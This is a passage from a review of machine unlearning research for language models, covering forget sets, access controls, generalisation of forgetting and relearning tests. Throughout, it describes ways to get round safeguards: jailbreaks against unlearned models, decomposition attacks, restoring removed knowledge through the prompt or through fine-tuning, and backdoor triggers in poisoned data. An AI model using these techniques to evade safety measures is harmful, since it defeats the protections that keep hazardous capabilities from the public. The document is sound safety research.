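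Their method deletes the unwanted examples that differ most from the material to preserve, and then retrains the model. On CIFAR-10, they had to delete 80% of the cat pictures to halve accuracy on cats when they chose the pictures at random, but only 50% when they used this method. On a set of online comments, a classifier's ability to recognise profane comments hardly changed until they had deleted about 80% of the profane ones. The classifier didn't need most of the examples, which supports the basic claim of the capability view.

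The guarantee that accompanies the definition can fail when a capability remains after its examples are removed. Allouah and colleagues prove that a model trained on the edited data has extra error on the unwanted material of at least α − δ, where δ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. Suppose someone removes most of the sums in one corner of the addition table. This changes the mix of inputs but not the right answer to each sum, so all the divergence comes from the inputs. If the divergence is exactly α, the guaranteed extra error is zero, and a network that has learned to add can still answer the missing sums.

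The distribution p₁ can cover unseen items, but someone still has to decide which items belong in it. In the test on comments, p₁ consisted of every comment containing one of five swear words, so an insult without any of those words counted as material to preserve.

### Listing what to keep

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, turn the problem round. The developer specifies what the model should keep, and the method removes everything else. The original model generates a large and varied body of text, which serves as a sample of what it knows. Training then pushes the model's predictions on such text towards giving every possible next word the same probability, while ordinary training on the retain set preserves the chosen skill. The loss is

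λ × (average log-probability of self-generated text) + (1 − λ) × (average error on the retain set),

where λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping.

Sasaki and colleagues tested Exclusive Unlearning on four models with 1 to 7 billion weights, keeping either medicine or mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to forget 40,000 listed harmful examples. They gave the models harmful questions and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safety training. The largest model was OLMo-2-7B. When medicine was the skill to keep, the copy trained to forget the listed examples gave no harmful answers to plain harmful questions, but it gave harmful answers to about 42% of jailbreaks. The Exclusive Unlearning copy did so for at most 0.3% of jailbreaks. Its average accuracy on four medical tests was 47.5%, compared with 50.6% for the original model.

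Sasaki and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the activations. Jailbreak wording moves a harmful question towards the region of ordinary questions, where a method aimed at the harmful region has little effect. Exclusive Unlearning also covers the ordinary region. The system replaces any nearly uniform output with a fixed, polite refusal, so the user doesn't see random words.

The method also takes away abilities that a general assistant needs. The same medical model went from 71.3% to 0.4% on school mathematics problems and did about as well as guessing on the general-knowledge test. Sasaki and colleagues accept this and recommend the method only for specialised products. They also found that training an unlearned model on 400 examples of ordinary instructions raised the attack success rate to about 40%, and concluded that the harmful abilities were suppressed. Exclusive Unlearning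 therefore offers a way to specify the target, but doesn't remove the capability.

Even the specification has gaps. The medical model could still answer some general questions about health and biology because their activations resembled those for medical questions. It might still answer a harmful question about pathogens for the same reason. When Sasaki and colleagues trained a new network on the retain set alone, it scored nearly zero, so medical skill depends on general language ability that the retain set doesn't teach. A developer who lists only medicine also keeps some of what medicine depends on, without knowing exactly what that includes.

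### Separate objectives for knowledge and behaviour

Atil and colleagues think the objective should depend on the kind of thing a developer wants to remove. Dangerous knowledge concerns what a model can recall or explain, while toxicity is a tendency to write abusively. They cite earlier work suggesting that models store facts in relatively stable places, whereas toxic output depends more on the later layers.

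To remove knowledge, they modified RMU to compare only the directions of activations, not their lengths, and to adjust α during training. An RMU-like objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, so for toxicity they trained a classifier at each of several layers to separate toxic from non-toxic text. Each classifier gives a direction in the activations that marks toxicity at that layer. The new objective penalises any activation that points along this direction or directly against it, and reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

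Their method for knowledge beat RMU on three of the four models, though on Qwen2.5-7B the combined score rose only from 0.30 to 0.33. On Llama3.1-8B it scored zero, below the original model's 0.29. So a method can fail completely on a particular model even when it has a separate objective for knowledge.

The results do support treating these as different problems, and doing so reduces one ambiguity in a forget set. A collection of abusive comments about chemistry could represent either chemistry or abuse, and the choice of objective determines which the method should remove, but not how much chemistry to remove. Many dangerous capabilities also fall outside both categories. Writing malware requires knowledge of computer systems, programming skill and planning, and a developer can't remove programming or planning without making the model much less useful to everyone else.

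## The case for controlling use instead of removing anything

A security engineer testing a company's network and a criminal attacking it may ask a model for the same program. The third view holds that the harm depends on who gets the program and what they do with it, so deleting examples and removing capabilities both target the wrong thing. Alkhatib and colleagues partly follow this approach by judging a deployed model on its outputs. Supporters of access controls would also check the person asking.

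### Removing data doesn't prevent outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removing the effect of training data from suppressing certain content in a model's outputs. Early work on unlearning mostly concerned classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers such as "cat" and "dog". Generative models can produce a huge range of text or images, and people began to expect unlearning to control those outputs too.

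Removal works on individual items in the training data, so it can't target what a model has learned by combining many items, which Bogen and colleagues call latent information. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The model can produce images that look like Mickey Mouse, although its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him. The data did include people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

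The developer could delete the holiday photographs too, but would again have to decide what belongs in the full set. With Spiderman, that would mean deciding whether to delete pictures of people in Halloween costumes.

*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports a similar result for text. It uses TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. A model that had never trained on the facts to be forgotten still revealed many of them when asked directly, because it had learned general patterns from the other profiles. For instance, if most of the invented authors had won prizes, a model could guess that an author it had not trained on had won one too.

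Suppression doesn't remove anything from the model either, so it probably wouldn't satisfy a law that requires a company to delete data from a model. But some laws only require suppression. In 2019 the European Union's highest court ruled that Google had to keep certain results out of searches made in member states, but didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. A company may even need to keep information in order to suppress it, because a filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block pictures of him.

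### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Language models can often do a new task from a description in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that a user can therefore put back what a developer has removed. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can describe a big striped cat, give it any name, and ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big", "striped" or "cat", which would also make the model worse on zebras or house cats.

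In symbols, let M be the original model, M̂ the unlearned model, and X̂ the inputs it should no longer handle. The claim is that some prompt gives

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂).

Addition modulo 113 shows how short that prompt can be. A language model retrained without any modular sums might have to guess the answers. But if the user writes "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more", the model can answer using ordinary arithmetic. The developer can't prevent this by removing more modular sums, because the model can now answer without having seen any.

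The same applies to Barez and colleagues' example of a model that works out an exploit from ordinary programming knowledge. The developer could keep that knowledge and either weaken the model's reasoning in general, which harms nearly everything it does, or try to train it never to combine those particular facts. Training an exception into a general skill is difficult, and a user may avoid the restriction by rewording the request.

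Better unlearning algorithms wouldn't solve this, because even a model that never trained on the removed material can learn it from the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect filters to be imperfect, since an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts or learn from a refusal which recipe is dangerous. Triantafillou and colleagues cite the paper by Shumailov and colleagues on the inherent limits of removal after training, and a 2026 position paper by Siddiqui and others, *Capability control should be a separate goal from alignment*.

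Shumailov and colleagues support their argument with worked examples, not experiments, and it is weaker the more the user has to supply. A user who types in a private telephone number gains nothing when the model repeats it, whereas one sentence is enough to restore modular addition. Dangerous laboratory work probably falls in between. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs a model only to explain the difficult steps, or to provide one missing detail that is harmless by itself. Deleting the recipe from the model wouldn't prevent it from giving either kind of help. But removing facts from the model can still prevent harm if they can't be derived and the user neither has them nor can find them elsewhere.

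### When forgotten facts should remain usable

Suppose a company deletes a novel from its model at the author's request, and the author later pastes in a chapter and asks for a summary. The company has no reason to want the model to fail. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to use forgotten material supplied in the prompt "contextual utility" and treats losing it as a defect.

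They tested six unlearning methods on Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, using TOFU with a 5% forget set. They put the relevant facts in the prompt and asked the models about the forgotten authors. On Gemma, the methods lowered performance by 15.5% to 100%. RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP, scored below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the model had the answer in its prompt but only repeated the syllable "den".

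Peng and colleagues corrected this by adding a third term to the usual training objective:

loss = −λ_f × (error on the forget set) + λ_r × (error on the retain set) + λ_c × (difference from the original model when the prompt contains the forgotten fact).

The three λs set the weight of each term. The minus sign rewards errors on the forget set, and the last term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to keep the model's answers close to the original model's when the user supplies the fact. The average score across three methods with the facts supplied rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. Scores without the facts changed by only about two or three percentage points, so the models still failed to recall the forgotten material on their own.

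Peng and colleagues restrict their aim to "benign but protected" content, such as books and personal records. If the content were a weapon recipe, the ability to use supplied facts would be dangerous, and it might be an advantage that a model treated with RMU can't do so. A method that disrupts everything the model writes about a topic may therefore resist reintroduction better than clean removal would, but it also prevents the model from helping a scientist who pastes in a paper on that topic. The developer has to choose one behaviour for everyone who uses those weights.

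### Requests that are harmful only from some people

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) shows why reading a request isn't enough to tell whether answering it is safe. A vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but someone trying to make a virus that escapes the immune system needs the same answer. Instead of asking how to make such a virus, the attacker may ask a series of ordinary questions like this one, which is called a decomposition attack.

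Unlearning gives a defender and an attacker the same model. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4%, but accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The model had mostly learned to refuse, and an attacker who had narrowed a problem to a few options could still use it to choose between them. On another model, Granite-4.2-3B, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell substantially, but so did general knowledge. The defender therefore got either a model that refused regardless of who was asking or a less capable one.

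Safety training and filters can take context into account, but most of that context comes from the user, and anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory. Wybitul concludes that the evidence about a user has to come from outside the conversation.

Bogen and colleagues add that the text alone isn't enough to judge some outputs. A model can suggest new drug molecules, but establishing which are safe takes laboratory experiments and human trials. They recommend combining technical methods with usage policies and licences, and expect regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, not whether its model is incapable of harm.

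The dual-use argument is weaker for material that has few legitimate uses. Bogen and colleagues accept that developers may be able to leave some of this data out of training, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. They object to extending this approach to school chemistry, from which a model can derive formulas for toxic molecules.

### How access controls would work

Wybitul's proposal has four steps:

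1. Experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories by field and risk.
2. The provider decides what proof a user needs for each category. In an example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.
3. A classifier assigns the model's output to a category.
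4. If the user lacks the required proof, the system refuses and explains how to get access. If the classifier is unsure, the system can answer but log the exchange for review.

Verification lets legitimate users get answers to requests that a provider now refuses, but it adds work for them on requests that the provider now answers. Wybitul puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user, and estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. That share is small, but the burden would fall heavily on biologists.

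The proposal has gaps. Wybitul notes that nobody had tested any of his suggested classifiers on these risk categories. A filter that is less capable than the model may miss a disguised request. Some countries don't issue the necessary certificates, and a qualified person who wants to cause harm could pass the check because a biosafety certificate doesn't prove good intentions. The system also links people's identities to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance.

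Access control can also use unlearning. Wybitul proposed a design in which the developer unlearns a sensitive field from the main model and trains a separate module to contain that knowledge, which the system activates only for verified users. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge inside it. Nobody had built this at the time of the proposal, and it would need a removal method that works.

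### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already controls access in this way. On 1 September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations "sharing identical model weights", according to its *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but extra safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic offered this for the life sciences through a verification programme and planned to do the same for cybersecurity. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations had access at first.

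Fable 5.1 keeps a dangerous capability in its weights. Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic relies on safeguards to keep the public from using that capability, and says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

The safeguards also block some harmless work. On certain topics, a less capable model answered queries in place of Fable 5, the previous version. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and that some of the blocked requests were harmless. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports that biology safeguards now produce 85% fewer false alarms on benign medical questions than Fable 5's original ones did. A provider can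 correct a separate filter without retraining the model, which is a practical advantage over changing the weights.

Anthropic's tests also support Wybitul's case for checking users outside the conversation. Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. But even with access controls, the developer has to decide what counts as dangerous. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps people fix software but can also help them attack it.

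### Published weights

All of these controls run on the provider's computers, so they don't protect a model once its weights are published. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers who build on an open-weight model have to add their own safeguards. Someone who wants to make a weapon has no reason to add them, and no provider can stop that person from supplying removed knowledge in the prompt. A thief who copied a hosted model's weights would also avoid the provider's filters and identity checks. The case for controlling use is therefore strongest for hosted models whose weights stay secure.

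## Does forgetting some examples spread to the others?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any protection has to be in the weights, but the developer usually has only some of the examples that taught a dangerous skill. An incomplete forget set would be enough to remove the skill if forgetting generalised as learning does. Nanda and colleagues' network, for example, learned to add modulo 113 from 30% of the sums. Forgetting would generalise in the same way if training the network to fail on a similar share made it fail on all of them.

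### Training a model on random answers

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tested whether forgetting spreads to other examples, using 21 multiple-choice tasks and Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model. They cut every question down to two options, so that guessing scores 50%. For each task, they trained the model on up to 1,000 questions with the right answers, then trained it again on the same questions, picking one of the two options at random each time. After the model's answers to those questions became nearly random, they tested it on new questions from the same task.

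They measured how far the forgetting had spread with a forget ratio:

forget ratio = (accuracy before forgetting − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy before forgetting − 0.5)

A ratio of 1 means that the model can only guess on new questions, and 0 means that it has lost nothing. If forgetting lowers a model's score from 95% to 55%, the ratio is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. If the model scored only 56% before, it was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, and a drop to 55% gives a ratio of 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17.

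The table gives percentage accuracy on new questions after forgetting for nine of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment with 100 and with 1,000 forgetting examples.

| Task | What the model has to judge | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 57 | 50 |
| CB | The same | 61 | 50 |
| MultiNLI | The same | 61 | 79 |
| WNLI | The same | 97 | 97 |
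| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 77 | 50 |
| PIQA | Which way of doing an everyday physical task would work | 71 | 69 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 84 | 76 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science questions | 84 | 86 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science questions | 66 | 50 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that forgetting spread well in entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another) but was mostly limited to the training examples in physical commonsense and science questions. But accuracy fell to chance on only two of the four entailment tasks, and it stayed at 97% on WNLI. They also stopped each run as soon as test accuracy fell below 50%, so a score of 50 means the model reached chance, but it might not have stayed there if the run had continued.

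They also rule out a shortage of examples as the main reason for poor spread. The results on PIQA and ARC Easy fit this conclusion, since ten times as many examples made almost no difference. But on BoolQ the larger set lowered accuracy from 77% to 50%, and on MultiNLI it left the model more accurate than the smaller set did. A developer who finds that forgetting hasn't spread therefore can't tell from these results whether a longer list will help.

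Forgetting spread further in tasks whose questions produced similar activations in the model. This similarity was the best predictor of which tasks the model would forget. Low initial confidence in the right answers went with more forgetting, but was at most a weak predictor. Task difficulty wasn't a predictor, and the model forgot far less of ARC Easy than of ARC Challenge. None of these features predicted which individual questions the model would forget, though the questions it learned first tended to be the last it forgot.

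Forgetting also spread to tasks outside the forget set. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions well but began to guess on entailment questions. Many tasks lost more accuracy when the model trained on random answers to a different task than on random answers to their own questions. How much accuracy was lost depended mostly on which task was tested rather than which task was in the forget set. Zhang and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with two other models and when they trained on wrong answers instead of random ones. For a developer, this is worse than no spread, because the method can leave the dangerous skill intact while damaging a harmless one.

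Even where forgetting spread, a linear probe could still recover the right answers from the activations about as well as before, so the training may only have suppressed the skill.

### Removing corruption from an incomplete list

Random answers are a crude way to make a model forget. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (*Corrective Machine Unlearning*, 2024) tested more careful methods on corrupted data, where the harm is easy to measure. Methods have trouble with poisoned data even when the developer has found all of it. Goel and colleagues gave each method a random share of the corrupted examples, from 10% to 100%, and left the rest in the training data.

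They corrupted CIFAR-10 in two ways. In the first, they put a small white patch in the corner of 500 images, 1% of the training set, and labelled them all as one class, so that the network would give that label to any image with the patch. In the second, they swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs, so that the network confused the two. They scored each method by its accuracy on new images with the patch, or on new cats and dogs.

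Retraining without the known poisoned images did not help until developers had found at least 80% of them. With 70% found, the 150 poisoned images left among 50,000 were enough to teach the network the trigger again. Retraining did exactly what example deletion requires, but the harmful behaviour survived. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data. Methods that continue training on the remaining data had the same weakness. With the cats and dogs, retraining worked steadily better as the share of known examples rose.

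With one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), forgetting did spread from a small sample. SSD estimates the ratio of each weight's importance for the forget set to its importance for the rest of the data, and shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. It removed the effect of the white patch using only 50 of the poisoned images (10%). But it lowered accuracy on unaffected images from 90.5% to about 81.6%, and it had no effect on the confusion between cats and dogs.

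Goel and colleagues use the ratios to explain the difference. For the patch, a few weights had ratios of up to about 800, whereas for the cats and dogs no ratio reached 200. The network seems to have stored its response to the patch in a few weights that it hardly used for anything else. Confusing cats with dogs involved many weights that the network also needed to recognise animals.

How far forgetting spreads also depends on the task. On medical scans with two possible labels, a method called Scrub, which pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from what they were, worked well even when given few of the poisoned scans. With two labels, moving away from the wrong one gives the right one, but with ten, the network still has to find the right one among the other nine. A developer removing a dangerous skill doesn't need the model to give a right answer instead, so experiments that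 require one may underestimate how far forgetting can spread.

Schoepf and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, organise such tests by regularity, or how much the corrupted examples have in common. The low-regularity task gives random images random wrong labels, the medium-regularity task swaps labels between two classes, and the high-regularity task uses a trigger that always leads to the same class. They run each task with ten different shares of the corrupted examples identified, from 10% to 100%, and check whether the network now labels the corrupted images correctly and still handles the others.

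How much a method can learn from a sample of bad examples depends on whether they share a pattern. If photographs are mislabelled at random, finding one gives no clue to which others are wrong, so the developer has to find each one. If every poisoned image has the same patch, 50 of them can be enough to identify the pattern. But a network can also relearn a regular pattern from the poisoned images that remain, which is why retraining failed on the patch. Other methods that rely on training with the remaining data may restore the pattern too, while a method that uses the known examples to find what they share has a chance of removing it.

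Most dangerous skills are regular, since their examples share methods and facts. But SSD also needed weights that ordinary data hardly used. Writing malware uses ordinary programming knowledge, so in this respect it is probably more like the cats and dogs than the white patch.

Goel and colleagues also considered using the known examples to find the rest. They cite results in learning theory suggesting that this may be impossible when the known set is small and the corruption is hard to detect. Their poisoning experiments had at most 500 known examples, each an image made up of 3,072 numbers.

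### Probability moves to paraphrases

In a language model, forgetting can fail to spread even from one wording of an answer to another. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.2 1B and TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. When asked which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in, the model originally answered that she writes in English to reach a global audience. The researchers then applied negative preference optimisation (NPO), a form of gradient ascent that eases off on examples the model has mostly forgotten. The score for the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model now answered "She mainly writes in English."

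This happens because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. When training lowers one, the total of the others has to rise. The numbers below are invented and assume that the other probabilities stay in the same proportions to each other.

| Possible answer | Before | After lowering the listed answer | After lowering all three English answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes in English to reach a global audience (listed) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
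| She mainly writes in English | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Her books are in English | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| She writes in Mandarin | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.425 |
| Everything else | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.425 |
| **Total for the three English answers** | **0.98** | **0.81** | **0.15** |

Unlearning raises the total probability of the unlisted answers from 0.10 to 0.95, so each becomes 9.5 times as likely. The probability of the listed sentence falls by 94%, but the chance that the model reveals the fact falls only from 98% to 81%. Real training also changes the relative probabilities of the unlisted answers, so they never all increase by exactly the same factor.

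To check that this was general, Li, Wang and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had another language model judge how close each was in meaning to the original answer. The most probable fifth were the closest. After NPO, the model's answers were almost as close as those, and clearly closer than the answers of a model retrained without the facts. The likely paraphrases became more probable during NPO and stayed that way. Under plain gradient ascent, their probability rose at first and then collapsed, and the model ended up repeating the word "always".

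*ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar seesaw at the level of single words. If a model has several likely next words, making the top one less likely makes the second more likely, and that word may reveal the same information. If it has only one likely word, the probability spreads over random words and the output stops making sense. The listed answer gets a low score in both cases, so a low score doesn't show whether the model has really forgotten the information.

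As a remedy, Li, Wang and colleagues have the model generate high-confidence answers to each question in the forget set, then train it to lower the probability of these along with the original answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a tenth of the authors to forget, this method scored 0.64 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for retraining. With only 1% to forget, the scores were 0.49, 0.44 and 0.62. The gain over NPO was larger in the 1% case, but the method still fell well short of retraining.

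It extends the list to new wordings of the answers, but only for the questions the developer supplied. The last column of the table also shows a drawback. Probability removed from some answers must go to others, and here much of it goes to the false claim that the author writes in Mandarin.

### How the training text expresses a fact

Some of the difficulty of unlearning may come from how the model first learned the facts. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same facts in different forms and then tried to remove some of them. One of their datasets has 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as who someone's father is, and they tried to remove 100 of these facts. They trained one copy of each model on a single sentence for each fact, another on three paraphrases of each fact, and a third on short biographies that combined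 many facts about a person.

They scored selectivity by strengthening the unlearning step by step and comparing how fast the model lost the target facts and the other facts. They tested it with wordings it hadn't trained on. A score of 0.5 means the model loses both at the same rate, and a higher score means it loses the target facts first.

Models trained on paraphrases unlearned at least as well as models trained on single sentences in 44 of 48 comparisons, although many of the differences were small. One of the larger differences was with Llama 2 7B, where the score rose from 0.57 to 0.65. Paraphrases also helped the models learn. On unseen wordings, Llama 2 7B gave the missing part of a fact an average probability of 0.68 after training on paraphrases and 0.47 after training on single sentences. So knowledge that generalised better across wordings was somewhat easier to remove across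 wordings. The forget set didn't need to contain the original training text, and new paraphrases of a fact often worked better.

The biographies were much harder. Scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.61 and were mostly close to 0.5, so removing a person's birthplace tended to also remove the occupation and relatives of that person or of other people. When Wu and colleagues instead removed everything about 12 people, every score rose by 0.02 to 0.13. Writing the biographies with a separate sentence for each fact raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14.

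Wu and colleagues recommend writing training data with later unlearning in mind. This could work for a company that adds customer records to a finished model, a setting similar to their experiments. It helps less with dangerous skills, because a developer who already knows which passages are dangerous could leave them out instead of rewriting them, and because scientific papers mix hazardous details with ordinary biology. The researchers also tested only facts that the models learned in a short additional round of training, so their results may not hold for knowledge from the main training run.

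### Choosing what goes into the forget set

All these experiments began with a list of examples to forget. In practice, a developer who is asked to stop a model from reproducing a song has to decide which texts to unlearn. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) call this forget set curation in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, and they built CleanSlate, a benchmark for it with 4,616 songs and 50 books.

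Finding the full set of examples to forget is hard even for a single song. Lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in one training collection. Copies on the web turn up in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Some of the text can even be older than the song. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, so about a fifth of its lyrics match passages in data collected before its release.

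CleanSlate gives a model 100 characters of a work and checks whether it assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100. Each request names 50 works, and the model should forget passages from those works while keeping passages from others. Jha and colleagues made forget sets by searching training data for text that resembled the works. For comparison, they made another set from the exact passages used in the test, which no real developer would have. They combined these sets with three unlearning methods: SimNPO, a variant of NPO; UNDIAL, which retrains a model on adjusted versions of its own outputs; and RMU.

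The table gives averages for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The percentages are reductions in the number of passages the models can reproduce, and the last column is the average change on six tests of general ability.

| Forget set | Method | Requested works | Other works | General ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
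| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Exact test passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Exact test passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Exact test passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

With SimNPO, whether the model lost the requested passages depended on the forget set. With UNDIAL, the imperfect list from keyword search worked almost as well as the exact passages. But every combination that suppressed most of the requested text also suppressed most of the text the model should have kept. Giving SimNPO the exact passages also badly damaged some models' other abilities. Llama 3.1 8B lost 37.6 points on a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Qwen3 8B lost 21.9 points on factual questions about the songs and books, which it should still have been able to answer.

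Jha and colleagues suggest that models forget other works because the works share text. This is plausible for songs full of stock phrases, but it probably can't explain why Llama 3.1 8B lost every passage from the other works under SimNPO. The training may instead have weakened the model's general ability to recite text. If so, forgetting spread from the examples to a broader capability than anyone had asked to remove.

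The forget sets also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their contents. And CleanSlate measures exact recitation, which is much narrower than a skill such as planning an attack. It is harder for a developer to decide whether a page of microbiology belongs to a weapons capability than to check whether a passage belongs to a song, and a mistake about the microbiology would damage neighbouring material that is more valuable than song lyrics.

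### When to expect forgetting to spread

Forgetting is most likely to spread when the examples share a feature that is rare in the rest of the data, such as the white patch on the poisoned images. It may also spread between wordings of a single fact if the method targets more than one wording. This could apply to a laboratory protocol, because several papers may describe the same steps in different words, but forgetting one protocol may do little to another that reaches the same result. Working from a sample of examples is less likely to work for writing malware. The examples vary widely and mostly teach ordinary programming, so the method will probably miss part of the skill or make the model a worse programmer.

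A developer can estimate how far forgetting spreads by holding back a fifth of the known examples, unlearning the rest, and testing the model on those held back. This works best when the known examples are a random sample of all the relevant ones, as they were in Goel and colleagues' experiments. An experts' list of hazardous papers isn't random, because experts find the obvious papers first. The model might fail on every held-back example and still retain what it learned from papers that nobody thought to list. The developer also has to test harmless neighbouring subjects, since a method that suppresses everything nearby would pass the first test.

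## Is an unlearned capability gone or only hidden?

A model that fails every held-out question may have lost the capability or may only have stopped showing it. Probing its activations may not reveal which. Li and colleagues' linear probes recovered almost no correct answers from a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, yet Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that jailbreaks still get such models to answer. Researchers therefore train the model a little further and measure how much of the capability returns.

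### The relearning test

Training the model on the forget set again and counting the steps until it recovers is an ambiguous test, because that training also teaches the facts. A high score afterwards may be new learning. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using independent facts, which nobody could work out from one another. Suppose a model has unlearned the dates of many twentieth-century events. The tester trains it on the right dates for most of them, then asks about the rest. The date of a treaty doesn't help anyone work out when the World Health Organization began, so if the model now gets that date right, the date was probably still in its weights after unlearning.

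Training on some dates can bring back others because the developer unlearned them all together. If the method taught the model a general habit of answering questions about dates wrongly, training on the correct dates for some events will weaken that habit for all of them. To check that the facts are independent, the tester gives the same training to a model that never knew any of the dates. If that model also improves on the remaining dates, they weren't independent of the ones used in training.

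Deeb and Roger also give a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. In a world where it dated from 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. Removal succeeds if nobody could tell from the weights after unlearning which world they came from:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to answers that a model can't guess from general knowledge.

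They tested three methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. Three collections of facts came from the model's main training. These were dates of events, questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and WMDP questions chosen to share little information. For the fourth, Deeb and Roger invented people and birthdays and taught them to the model in a short extra round of training. They divided each collection into five parts of 157 questions, using four for the further training and one for the test. Their main measure was

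recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the test part after further training) / (original model's accuracy on it after the same training).

For facts from the main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. If the original model scored 80%, for example, the unlearned one would score at least 70%. The rate isn't corrected for guessing, but guessing among four options would give a score of only 25%, or a rate of 31% in this example. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, the model did well on the dates again after further training.

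For the invented birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never trained on the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same further training, so those two methods may have removed nearly all of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that a short extra round of training changes a model only superficially, which makes the change easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly found that, under unlearning, models that handle both images and text lost facts from an extra round much faster than facts from the main training. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors in an extra round, so good results on TOFU probably overstate how well a method would remove dangerous knowledge.

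To check that the relearning test can detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to contain some. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those birthdays by changing only the second half. The unlearned birthdays were therefore still in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on them to 35%, and the relearning test brought it back up to 83%.

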